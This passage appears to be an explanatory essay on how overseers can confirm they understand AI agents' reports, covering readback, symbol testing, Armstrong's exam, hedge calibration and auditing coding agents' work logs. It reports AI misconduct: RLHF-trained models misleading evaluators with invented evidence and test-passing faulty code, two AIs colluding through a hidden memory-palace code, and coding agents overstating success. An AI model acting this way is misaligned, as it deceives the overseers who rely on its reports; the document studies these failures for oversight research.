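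A click on one of two buttons carries at most one bit of information, and usually less, because the agent can guess what the user will do. If a user approves 95% of requests, the average information in each response is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. More importantly, the click records what the user decided, not what they believed. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called "build-src", which contains the only copy of some source code. A user who knows this might approve because the project is abandoned, while one who thinks the folder holds temporary build files might approve to save space, so the agent can't tell from the click whether the user understood the request.

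The prompt could instead ask the user to choose, from eight descriptions, what the deletion will remove. The answer could carry up to three bits, and someone guessing at random would be right one time in eight. The user who believes that the folder holds temporary files would choose the wrong description, and the agent could stop. Some websites already make users type the name of a project before deleting it. Users only have to repeat the name word for word, so this catches someone who has selected the wrong project but not someone who doesn't know what the project contains.

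Questions like these take time, and because people try to keep joint effort to a minimum, users will probably resent them or stop reading them. Pilots face the same pressure. Cardosi notes that a bare "roger" in place of a readback is often necessary when the frequency is congested, so the check tends to disappear when traffic is heaviest. A user facing 50 prompts an hour is in a similar position. It makes sense to save the questions for steps that are hard to reverse and let the agent carry out harmless steps without asking.

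Confirmation habits can improve, though. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix compared recordings from American approach-control facilities and found that pilots gave full readbacks 60% of the time in 1996 and more than 82% in 2004.

### Testing a signal before anyone relies on it

Readback tests whether one person understood one message. A designer can also test a signal on a sample of people before using it, as standards bodies do with warning symbols.

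ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), or ISO 9186-1, sets out a method for testing whether people understand a symbol. Each participant sees a symbol with a phrase or photograph showing where they might come across it, and writes an answer to "What do you think this symbol means?" If the symbol calls for action, they also write what they would do. They can write "Don't know". Nobody sees more than 15 symbols or two versions of the same one, and the order varies from person to person. The symbol's score is the percentage of correct answers.

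The participants have to answer in their own words, and the scorers have to reject vague answers. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a redesign of American safety symbols, illustrates this with a picture of a hand and gears. "Gears and hand" is a poor answer because it only describes the picture, and "be careful" is too vague about what to do. A good answer says that moving gears could injure you and that you should keep your hand away from the machine.

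ISO 9186-1 leaves the pass mark to the organisations that adopt symbols. Researchers often use 67%, although they disagree about where it comes from. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* attributes it to ISO 3864, while *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* attributes a figure of 66.7% to ISO 9186-1. The American standard, ANSI Z535.3, is stricter. According to the 1991 protocol, its draft recommended that at least 85% of answers be correct and no more than 5% be critical confusions, which are dangerous misreadings such as taking a symbol to mean the opposite of what was intended.

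The cap on critical confusions matters because some wrong answers are much worse than others. A symbol that 90% of people understand fails if another 8% take it to mean the opposite, while one that 86% understand and 14% don't recognise would pass. Someone who doesn't recognise a symbol may ask about it, but someone who has reversed its meaning will confidently do the wrong thing.

Many official symbols do badly in these tests. The fibreboard study tested 22 safety signs on workers in the industry, and the average score was 66.6%. Thirteen signs reached 67%, only five passed 85%, and four scored below 40%. More workers thought the sign for an overhead obstacle warned of falling objects (38.7%) than gave the right answer (35%). Another sign shows that an emergency door opens by sliding to the left. Sixty-six workers understood it, but 65 thought it meant the exit was on the left, a mistake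 that could send people away from the door in a fire.

These scores may even overstate the workers' understanding, because the workers chose from a list of possible meanings. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that the 2022 revision of ANSI Z535.3 dropped multiple-choice testing as outdated. *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension* found a similar pattern in another set of signs, where only "No smoking" scored above 85% and "Do not use this lift" scored 16.6%.

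A designer could test an agent's status words in the same way. Suppose "complete" means only that the agent's process ended without an error. The designer shows a screenshot to 100 people like the intended users and asks what the word means and what they would do next. "The program stopped without crashing" is a correct answer, but "It's done" is too vague to count. "The code has been checked and is safe to release" is a critical confusion, and if more than five people wrote it, the word would fail by the American rule. The valve light at Three Mile Island would probably have failed such a test.

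The test takes little effort, and it catches mistakes that a proof about the display would miss. But a pass only shows how well users understand the display in general, not whether the particular person in charge does. If 5% of users misread "complete", they will probably misread it every time, so one overseer in 20 would be wrong whenever the word appears. The method also needs a fixed vocabulary, but a language model writes a new summary for each job, so designers cannot test its sentences in advance.

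### Armstrong's exam

People can pass a test without having the knowledge it was meant to measure, so passing one test does not show that a person has understood. *Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends asking a series of varied questions and paying close attention to where the answers go wrong. Armstrong's exam takes this much further by drawing the question at random from a set so large that no one could prepare for each one.

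Armstrong set out the idea in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017). He was concerned with AI systems that tell people things that are true but misleading or impossible for them to follow. An AI might truthfully say that a strategy will reduce cancer without mentioning that it does so by killing everyone. Or it might make a true statement about ratios of proteins that means nothing to a layman and little to an expert. Armstrong argues that someone who has understood an explanation should be able to answer new questions about it, so the AI's reward should depend on whether they can.

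The exam involves two AIs and one human:

1. Both AIs start with the same beliefs about some subject, expressed as a probability distribution *P*. The designers choose a very large set of yes/no questions about the subject.
2. The first AI receives new evidence and updates its beliefs to *P*′. It then talks to the human and tries to get them to understand *P*′. It does not know which question will come up.
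3. The human goes to the second AI, which still has only *P*. A random draw picks one question from the set, and the second AI rewrites it in terms the human is likely to understand. It cannot see, hear or question the human.
4. The human answers yes or no. Both AIs get a reward if the answer is right.

The second AI explains the questions to the human, who may find them too technical to understand alone. It must not have the new evidence, because it could then work out the answers and give them away if it wanted the human to pass. It also must not have a conversation with the human, because it could then work out what the first AI had said and tell the human how to answer.

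The designers choose questions that are close to 50-50 under *P* for a related reason. If *P* already made a yes answer 99% likely, the second AI could word the question so that yes sounded obvious, and the human would answer correctly without having learned anything from the first AI. When a question is near 50-50, the second AI has almost no information about the answer to reveal through its wording. A little new evidence can also make either answer the more likely one, so the answer depends on what the first AI learned.

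The answers can still be lopsided once the evidence is in. If the news is bad in every respect, the answer to 80% of the questions might be no, and the first AI could skip the explanation and tell the human always to say no. Armstrong prevents this by including the negation of every question. If "Will the reservoir be full in June?" is in the set, so is "Will the reservoir not be full in June?" Exactly half the answers are then yes, whatever the evidence, and a human who always gives the same answer scores 50% on average.

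Testing the human after every message would be tedious, so Armstrong makes it a surprise test that happens with some small probability ε. The first AI cannot tell which conversations will lead to a test, so it has to prepare the human every time. Suppose a good explanation raises the human's chance of a right answer from 50% to 90%. If a right answer earns the AI a reward *R*, the explanation is worth 0.4ε*R* to it on average. If the AI gives up nothing by explaining well, any ε above zero gives it a reason to explain well. If it gives up reward *c*, *R* must be larger than *c*/(0.4ε), so a test held once in 1,000 messages needs a reward of more than 2,500*c*.

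Rare tests are enough to motivate the AI, but they tell an outsider little about how well the human understands. To measure that, someone has to ask many questions. Suppose the human answers 50 random questions and gets 45 right. Someone guessing would do this well about twice in a billion attempts. The 95% interval for the human's accuracy over the whole set, by Wilson's formula, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

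with *p* = 0.9, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96. This comes to about 79% to 96%. With 450 right out of 500, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 92%. The number of questions in the full set hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, which is why a short exam can cover a set of billions.

The exam would be simpler for a coding agent, because people can already understand questions drawn from its log. Suppose an agent has reviewed 40 files of similar length. The software picks two groups of five at random and asks the user which group the agent read more lines in. Before the job starts, there may be no reason to favour either group, so the question is 50-50, and swapping the groups gives its negation (ignoring ties). There are more than 200 billion such questions, counting the swapped versions. A user who knows that the agent read the payments code closely and skimmed the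 rest could answer many of them. The right answers come from the log, and no second AI is needed.

In Armstrong's version, the right answers come from *P*′, which is what the first AI believes. If that AI is mistaken, a human who shares its mistake will pass. The exam therefore tests whether the human's beliefs match the AI's, and it needs some way to read *P*′ from the AI. Armstrong regards extracting a formal property of a model from an AI as conceptually the easy part.

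### Passing without understanding

The most serious objection to the exam is that the two AIs could use the human to carry information the human doesn't understand. A reader of *True understanding comes from passing exams* suggested that the first AI could compress its evidence into a short code. The human would memorise the code by picturing objects in the rooms of an imagined building, a technique called a memory palace. The second AI would then translate the technical question into something like "Is the third object in your memory palace a warm colour?" The human would answer correctly without learning anything about the subject.

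Armstrong first replied that the second AI gets no information from the human. The reader pointed out that it doesn't need any, because it only has to tell the human where to look. Armstrong accepted that the trick could work if the human was able and willing to do better with a memory palace than by understanding. But he called it brittle, since both AIs have to know exactly how the code is arranged. Designers might be able to break the trick by making each AI less certain about the other. Armstrong said the "big unknown" was whether memorised data would beat something close to understanding when there are a billion or more questions.

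Arithmetic partly supports him. A human who has memorised 100 yes/no facts can recall the answers to 100 questions and their negations. For any other question, the second AI must either ask the human to combine several facts, which soon becomes too hard to do mentally, or point to a stored fact that usually has the same answer. The second method could work well if most of the questions depend on a few underlying facts. If every question about a company's prospects depends mainly on whether it wins one lawsuit, a code containing that single fact would score well. So a large set of questions gives little protection unless the questions are varied enough that no short list of facts answers most of them.

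Another reader similarly objected that an AI could compress a table of questions and answers with no understanding involved. Armstrong answered that the table would have to run on a human mind, and "understanding helps us run things like that". This is plausible for a person who has to answer unfamiliar questions quickly, but it is a claim about human memory, and no experiment in the discussion tests it.

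The human could also refuse to take part. A user who wants to know what an agent did has no reason to memorise coloured objects and would probably find the request suspicious. This is some defence against an elaborate code, but an AI might find a subtler code, such as a set of slogans that feel like an explanation and happen to produce the right answers. Armstrong said he remained wary of something like this.

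### Who chooses the questions

The exam also depends on asking about the right things. One reader argued that if the questions cover the AI's beliefs evenly, most will concern differences no human cares about. A person could then fail despite understanding the important news, or pass without understanding it. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem and said he was thinking about it.

If the questions that matter make up a tenth of the set, a user can get all of them wrong and still score 90%. The questions about groups of files have this weakness, because they check whether the user knows where the agent looked, but not whether the user knows if the agent ran the tests after its last change or left a password in the code.

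One comment in the discussion suggested having a third AI write the questions. It would earn a reward when the second AI rated a question near 50-50, when the first AI could answer it, and when the human got it wrong. This would lead it to look for gaps in the human's understanding, as an examiner should. But the comment acknowledged that this probably isn't quite right, because the third AI would also be rewarded for questions that no human could answer. It suggested adding a term based on the AIs' predictions of whether the human will succeed, but didn't work out the details. Even then, the gaps the third AI finds may not matter.

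Another reader doubted that suitable sets of questions exist. The exam needs a huge number of formally defined questions that people cannot understand as written but could understand after translation. The only examples this reader could think of were questions like whether the 2,356th variable of a complicated system will exceed 21.783 at a certain time, and it is hard to see how anyone could explain that in terms a person would care about. Armstrong had already noted that if people can understand the questions as written, the AI could simply answer them.

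For an agent with a log, the questions can be in plain language from the start, and a short list of important ones may be more useful than billions of trivial ones. Before merging the code, a user might have to say whether the agent read every file, whether it ran the tests on the final version, and which problems it left open. It is easier to coach people to pass a test with a short list of questions, so the software should draw the questions at random and vary their wording. Someone still has to decide what to include, as with a display's task specification, and an overseer can pass without knowing about whatever the designer left out.

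## The case for choosing words by how people read them

Exams and readbacks catch a misreading only after someone has written the report. Some researchers would rather prevent it by choosing the report's words according to how people read them. In their view, a report means in practice whatever it leads its reader to believe. If "should start normally" leaves most users 90% sure that a program will start, an agent should write it only when the chance is about 90%, regardless of what the agent's designers intended the phrase to mean.

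Designers can't test a model's sentences in advance, but they can measure how people read words that recur across reports, such as "likely" and "certain". Most of the research is therefore about reports of confidence.

### Messages that produce the same belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) give the most exact version of this view in *Translating Neuralese*. They studied software agents that learned to cooperate in games, such as getting two cars across a junction when neither can see the other. The agents sent each other strings of numbers, a code that no person had designed. Nobody spoke both this code and English, so there were no existing translations to learn from. They therefore matched messages by their effect, treating a string of numbers and an English phrase as having the same meaning if they induce the same belief in a listener.

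Let *x* be the speaker's situation, *y* what the listener can already see, and *z* the message. The listener's belief after the message is

β(*z*, *y*) = *p*(*x* | *z*, *y*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*x*, *y*) / Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> *p*(*z* | *x*′) *p*(*x*′, *y*).

This is Bayes' rule. The listener starts from how common each situation is and gives more weight to those in which the speaker would be likely to send *z*. To score a translation from *z* to *z*′, Andreas and colleagues measure how far apart the two resulting beliefs are and average over the contexts in which speakers use the messages:

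*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[*D*(β(*z*, *y*) ‖ β(*z*′, *y*))], where *D*(β ‖ β′) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> β(*x*) ln(β(*x*)/β′(*x*)).

The quantity *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more, so the best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

In an invented example, an agent either has or has not run the tests on its final code, and the user considers both equally likely. The agent sends "code 7" in 90% of the cases where it ran the tests and 10% of the cases where it didn't. A user who knew these rates would be 90% sure, on seeing code 7, that the agent had run the tests.

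Suppose human programmers who have run the tests write "done" and "tests run" 45% of the time each, while those who haven't write "done" 30% of the time and "tests run" 5% of the time. A reader who sees "done" is then 45/(45 + 30) = 60% sure that the tests were run, and one who sees "tests run" is 45/(45 + 5) = 90% sure. The divergence from code 7 is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23 for "done" and zero for "tests run". So "tests run" is the right translation, even though programmers use it half as often as the agent uses code 7.

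Andreas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a listener can lose through an imperfect translation. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the listener always picks the action with the highest expected reward, and *q* is at most *D*, then the average loss is at most √(2*D*). For a divergence of 0.005, the limit is 0.1. For "done", it is about 0.67, which guarantees very little.

Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs in translation, rather than just lead the listener to the right action, because they wanted people to understand the system as well as work with it. They show how the two aims can conflict with an example about three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a shape that only the speaker knows. The hexagon and the only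 shape with few sides are large, while the other many-sided shape is small. To be sure that the listener pulls the right lever for the hexagon, a translator would have to call it "few", which is false. Similarly, an agent that described all its code as untested might get users to check it more carefully, but they would be wrong about the code it had tested.

### What people take "likely" to mean

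The formula assumes that the listener knows how often the speaker uses each message in each situation, but users don't know this about an AI system. They will probably read "very likely" from a model much as they would from a colleague, so a designer needs to find out how people read the phrase in general.

Since at least 1967, psychologists have asked people what probability they take phrases such as "likely" to mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combthe results of several such studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, people put "almost certain" at 0.92, "very likely" at 0.853, "likely" at 0.655 and "toss-up" at 0.5.

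These averages hide a good deal of disagreement. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Nobody could check the statements, so the readers' own knowledge had little influence. As a group, the readers put the 14 uncertainty phrases in a consistent order, as people had in earlier studies. But Belem and colleagues note that individuals can differ considerably, so a word that is right for the average reader may mislead a particular overseer. A designer could address this by asking each overseer what probability they attach to each of a dozen hedges, and then choosing words for that person.

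Language models read hedges too, for instance when an agent summarises a subagent's report. Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same task, and seven read the phrases much as people do. When the statements were checkable facts, however, the models' readings depended far more than people's on whether the statement was true. In one test, ChatGPT wrote headlines about scientists who thought a finding "probable". It wrote that the scientists "conclude" that humans drive climate change, but only that their study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and a higher risk of autism. ChatGPT had mixed its own view of the claims with the scientists'. An agent that did this when summarising a subagent's report would change the hedges before the overseer saw them.

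### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

The best-known measurements of how people read a model's confidence are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Steyvers and colleagues use the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers as its confidence. Users normally see only the text, so the researchers tested how well people can tell from the text alone whether an answer is right.

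The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well the model's own confidence tracks its accuracy and how well readers' confidence in its answers does. To measure each side, Steyvers and colleagues sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (|*B*<sub>*m*</sub>|/*N*) × |conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) − acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>)|,

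where *B*<sub>*m*</sub> is a band and *N* the total number of answers. If readers are 90% confident in ten answers and six are right, that band has an error of 0.3.

The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model and its readers separate right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Someone can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. For example, a reader who gives 55% confidence to every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out the wrong answers.

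The study's 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which covered academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions. All three models are now well out of date.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models gave by default. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Readers' AUCs were 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. Readers were also much worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. The explanations did not convey the useful information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

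In the second experiment, the other 179 people read explanations in which the model said it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". The explanations were long, short, or only the hedge and the answer. Readers were more confident when the model expressed more certainty, as they should be, but across the models they were also more confident when the explanation was longer. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The extra words did not help readers spot errors, since the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the hedge and answer alone. An agent that writes a longer closing summary could therefore make users more confident in its work without giving them better reason to be.

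Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the hedge always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the existing ratings where it did, and both gaps narrowed. They did not run a new experiment with matched hedges. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also gave their own answers, and matched hedges did not make these more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but not replace it with a better one. A programmer who learns that an agent is unsure about a change may be better able to resolve the doubt, because she can run the tests herself.

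### Whether models' hedges track their confidence

Steyvers and colleagues chose the hedges for the models. In ordinary use, a model generates its own hedges, and recent results suggest that they are often poorly chosen.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step separately by giving models the probabilities to describe. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, received simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. They chose from seven phrases for how probable the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and from another seven for how uncertain the prediction was. Models lost marks for contradicting their own usage, for instance by calling one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely", and for never using some of the phrases. They did not have to use the phrases as people do.

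The models were generally consistent when given the same input again, but their word choices were miscalibrated, especially when they described uncertainty. The first prompts contained 100 sampled probabilities for each prediction, so the miscalibration could have come from poor arithmetic. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test with the summary figures already calculated. The models became less sensitive to the subject of the prediction but stayed miscalibrated, so the problem seems to lie in turning numbers into words.

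A model could also use hedges consistently, but with its own meanings. If it always writes "perhaps" when it is 80% confident, a user who knows this can read it correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used it.

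Within one set of questions, that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a user who had learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicates on one kind of task would often misjudge it on another.

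The averages for different hedges were also close together. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the hedges. When they removed it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, whether a sentence has a hedge at all is more informative than which hedge it has. An overseer should notice when an agent that usually makes flat statements starts to hedge, but should not infer much from a change from "likely" to "possibly".

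Duan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's use of hedges with people's. They took the model's answers to a set of science questions and fitted a number to each hedge so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. The fitted value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for human readers, and the value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.92. A user who read GPT-4o's "very likely" the way people usually do would be far too confident in the answer.

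The exact figures may be unreliable. "Likely" scored 0.000, which would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word, but the word probably appeared in only a few answers. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" received the same value as "very likely", which also suggests a coarse fit. All the figures come from one older model on one set of questions. The same study has stronger evidence of a mismatch, though. When Duan and colleagues used the human table to interpret GPT-4o's hedges on school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.41, which is below chance. Anyone who read the hedges in the ordinary way would have tended to trust the wrong answers more than the right ones. The human readings did better than chance on most of the other question sets in the study.

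### Training models to hedge faithfully

If models choose hedges badly, developers can train them to choose better. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) applied the view directly in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* by training a model to choose hedges according to how people read them. They asked the model each question ten times and measured its confidence in an answer as the share of the other answers that did not contradict it. They then used a table of human readings to find the phrase that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%. A second model worked the phrase into the answer, and they trained the original model on the results.

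"Faithful" has a special sense here. A faithful hedge is one that matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the record supports the claim. The score for a response is

*F* = 1 − the average of |*D*(*a*) − *C*(*a*)| over its assertions *a*,

where *C* is the model's confidence in an assertion and *D*, its decisiveness, is how certain the wording sounds to a reader. If the model's confidence is 0.4, a phrase that people read as 0.85 scores 0.55, and one that they read as 0.45 scores 0.95. To get an overall figure, Eikema and colleagues average the scores within each band of confidence and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

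Before training, the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 scored 0.52 on questions about obscure facts. Asking it to express uncertainty raised this to 0.58, and training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and the share of right answers fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. The trained model can sound odd when it names a film's director and says in the same sentence that he is unlikely to have directed it, but the reader at least knows not to rely on the name.

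*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. The model gives each sentence a confidence score, and the reward depends mainly on how close the score is to the model's actual confidence, again estimated from repeated answers. The model also predicts how well its scores match. Among responses whose scores match better than average, training gives more weight to those where this prediction was accurate. Another model then replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

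On ten sets of questions, the average score for the numbers rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, and it barely changed after the numbers were rewritten into words. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Eikema and colleagues because they use a revised version of that measure. However, Liu and colleagues also applied the earlier method to the same two models and got 0.66 and 0.67. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. Small models with the right training can therefore report their confidence more faithfully than much more capable models without it.

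### How people respond to displays of uncertainty

These scores estimate, from tables of earlier readings, what readers will believe. Two studies from 2026 tested how people respond when an interface shows a model's uncertainty, and both found complications.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. Replacing words with numbers therefore doesn't settle what readers believe, because they can disagree about what the same number measures.

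In a survey of 1,000 American users, the same researchers found that asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways to check an answer. They then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either with one of five indicators of confidence or sources or with none. The indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The disappearance is a minor problem, since people no longer need a confidence label at that point. The small size of the first effect is a bigger problem for designers who hope a label will change what users believe.

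In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions. Each person received a model's answers, half of them wrong, and could search the web or follow links to check them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

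Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to do less checking elsewhere, as if they took the scores as a substitute for it. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed in how they calculated uncertainty and how they looked, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. The questions were also very hard for lay people, which left little room for improvement. Even so, adding step-by-step scores to make users more careful could lead them to check less.

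### Rewarding the reader's reaction

If a good report is one that gives readers the right belief, developers might try to improve reports by training a model on how readers react. But the model could learn to produce the desired reaction even when the facts don't justify it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or its solution to a programming problem, was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some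 of the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. Some wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to try.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the evaluators had little time and missed some errors, so errors of that kind earned as much reward as correct work. An overseer who skims an agent's summary before approving it is in much the same position as those evaluators. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length suggests that a model rewarded for making readers confident may only need to learn to write more.

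Defenders of the view can reply that this training should have aimed to match the reader's confidence to the model's own, not to win the reader's approval. Later work on faithful hedging follows this principle. The score *F* penalizes wording that sounds more certain than the model is, however much readers like it. Eikema and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, trained their models without asking anyone whether they found the answers convincing.

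This removes the direct reward for persuasion, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the score captures everything that affects the reader. Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 judge how decisive an answer sounded, using a table of how people read hedges. Its judgements agreed closely with the researchers' labels, but the researchers had used the same table for those labels. A long, fluent explanation that ends in "possibly" could score well and still leave readers too confident. To prevent this, developers would have to keep measuring what readers believe and use the results to correct the score, without rewarding the model for readers' approval.

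The second assumption is that the model's confidence can be measured and is worth passing on. Both methods infer confidence from agreement between repeated answers, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. An agent whose file list left out the hidden folders might say ten times out of ten that it had read every file. Its measured confidence would be 100%, and "certain" would convey that confidence faithfully, but the user would wrongly believe that the hidden files had been read. Liu and colleagues partly guard against this by also rewarding correct answers and confidence that tracks accuracy, but this works only because their training questions have known answers. Agreement between answers may also miss doubts that the model represents internally but never expresses, though it is unclear whether anyone can read those doubts.

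## The case for checking reports against the record of the work

A report can convey a model's confidence accurately and still be wrong, so people who audit agents hold that an agent's account of its work should count only as far as an independent record supports it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of "verifiable": evidence outside the model's own narrative must be able to show whether the work succeeded, whether it followed the rules and what important side effects it had. Asking the same model whether it succeeded does not meet this standard.

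The view suits coding agents well, because an auditor can often reconstruct what happened from the log without relying on the agent's summary.

### How to check a claim

The auditor first splits the report into claims that the record could support or contradict. "I fixed the login bug and all tests pass" contains at least two. For each claim, the auditor finds the relevant log entries, files or test results and checks whether they match the claim in object, scope, conditions and version. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives a real example of each kind of mismatch.

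| What has to match | What the agent reported | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An error message would appear on the card the user had asked about | The agent had edited a list on the Settings page |
| Scope | "All changes are in place" for a new dropdown menu | One form had the menu, but separate controls on the page still used text boxes |
| Conditions | The user would now see all the serious findings, because the default limit had risen from 100 to 20,000 | The interface always asked for 100, so the default never applied |
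| Version | The live service was "deployed and healthy" | The health check was for an older version, and the new one had not started |

The agents had done real work in all four cases. An auditor who asked only whether an edit or a health check had taken place would have passed every report.

The comparison can have four outcomes. The record may support the claim, contradict it, support only a weaker claim, or leave the matter open.

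### "Done"

The same study describes an agent that had to deliver merged code to an existing pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes on one branch (a line of development) to a project. This pull request took its changes from a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, all of which passed. It then pushed (uploaded) a branch and reported "Done".

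Here, "Done" implies at least four claims: that the agent merged the changes, that the tests passed, that the agent uploaded the result, and that the pull request now contains it. The project history, test output and push output support the first three, in that order. To check the fourth, an auditor has to look at the pull request itself, which had not changed because the agent had created a new branch in the main project instead of updating the one in the fork.

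The mistake surfaced because the user saw that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent pushed again under the expected branch name, which changed nothing, and then found that it had been pushing to the wrong repository. It pushed the merge to the fork and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new version and had no conflicts. If the agent had checked the pull request this way before reporting, it would have caught the error itself.

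Better testing would not have helped, because the mistake was about where the code went, and the tests covered only the code itself. A fixed status word would not have helped either, because software can send "completed" without checking the pull request.

### The mistakes developers catch

These cases come from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers began with 1,221 cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or corrected it, and they could classify 339 claims. Two researchers coded the claims independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting taxonomy has four categories and eleven subtypes.

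| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Required part missing; promised condition not handled; intermediate result taken as proof of the final effect | An agent says database tables will exist because it called a setup routine, but the routine discards every command |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantity; wrong action; wrong check result | An agent reports 14 pending to-do items when the folder contains ten |
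| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unproven cause; incorrect rule | An agent blames one audio component for silence without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version | An agent says a fix is "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into more than one category. They cover only mistakes that a user noticed and an agent admitted. A missing feature is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why something works, so the true mix may differ.

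Repairing the damage took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.57). These times exclude the periods when the agent was waiting for the user's next message, so they leave out most of the human effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the annoyance may have been at the broken software rather than the false report.

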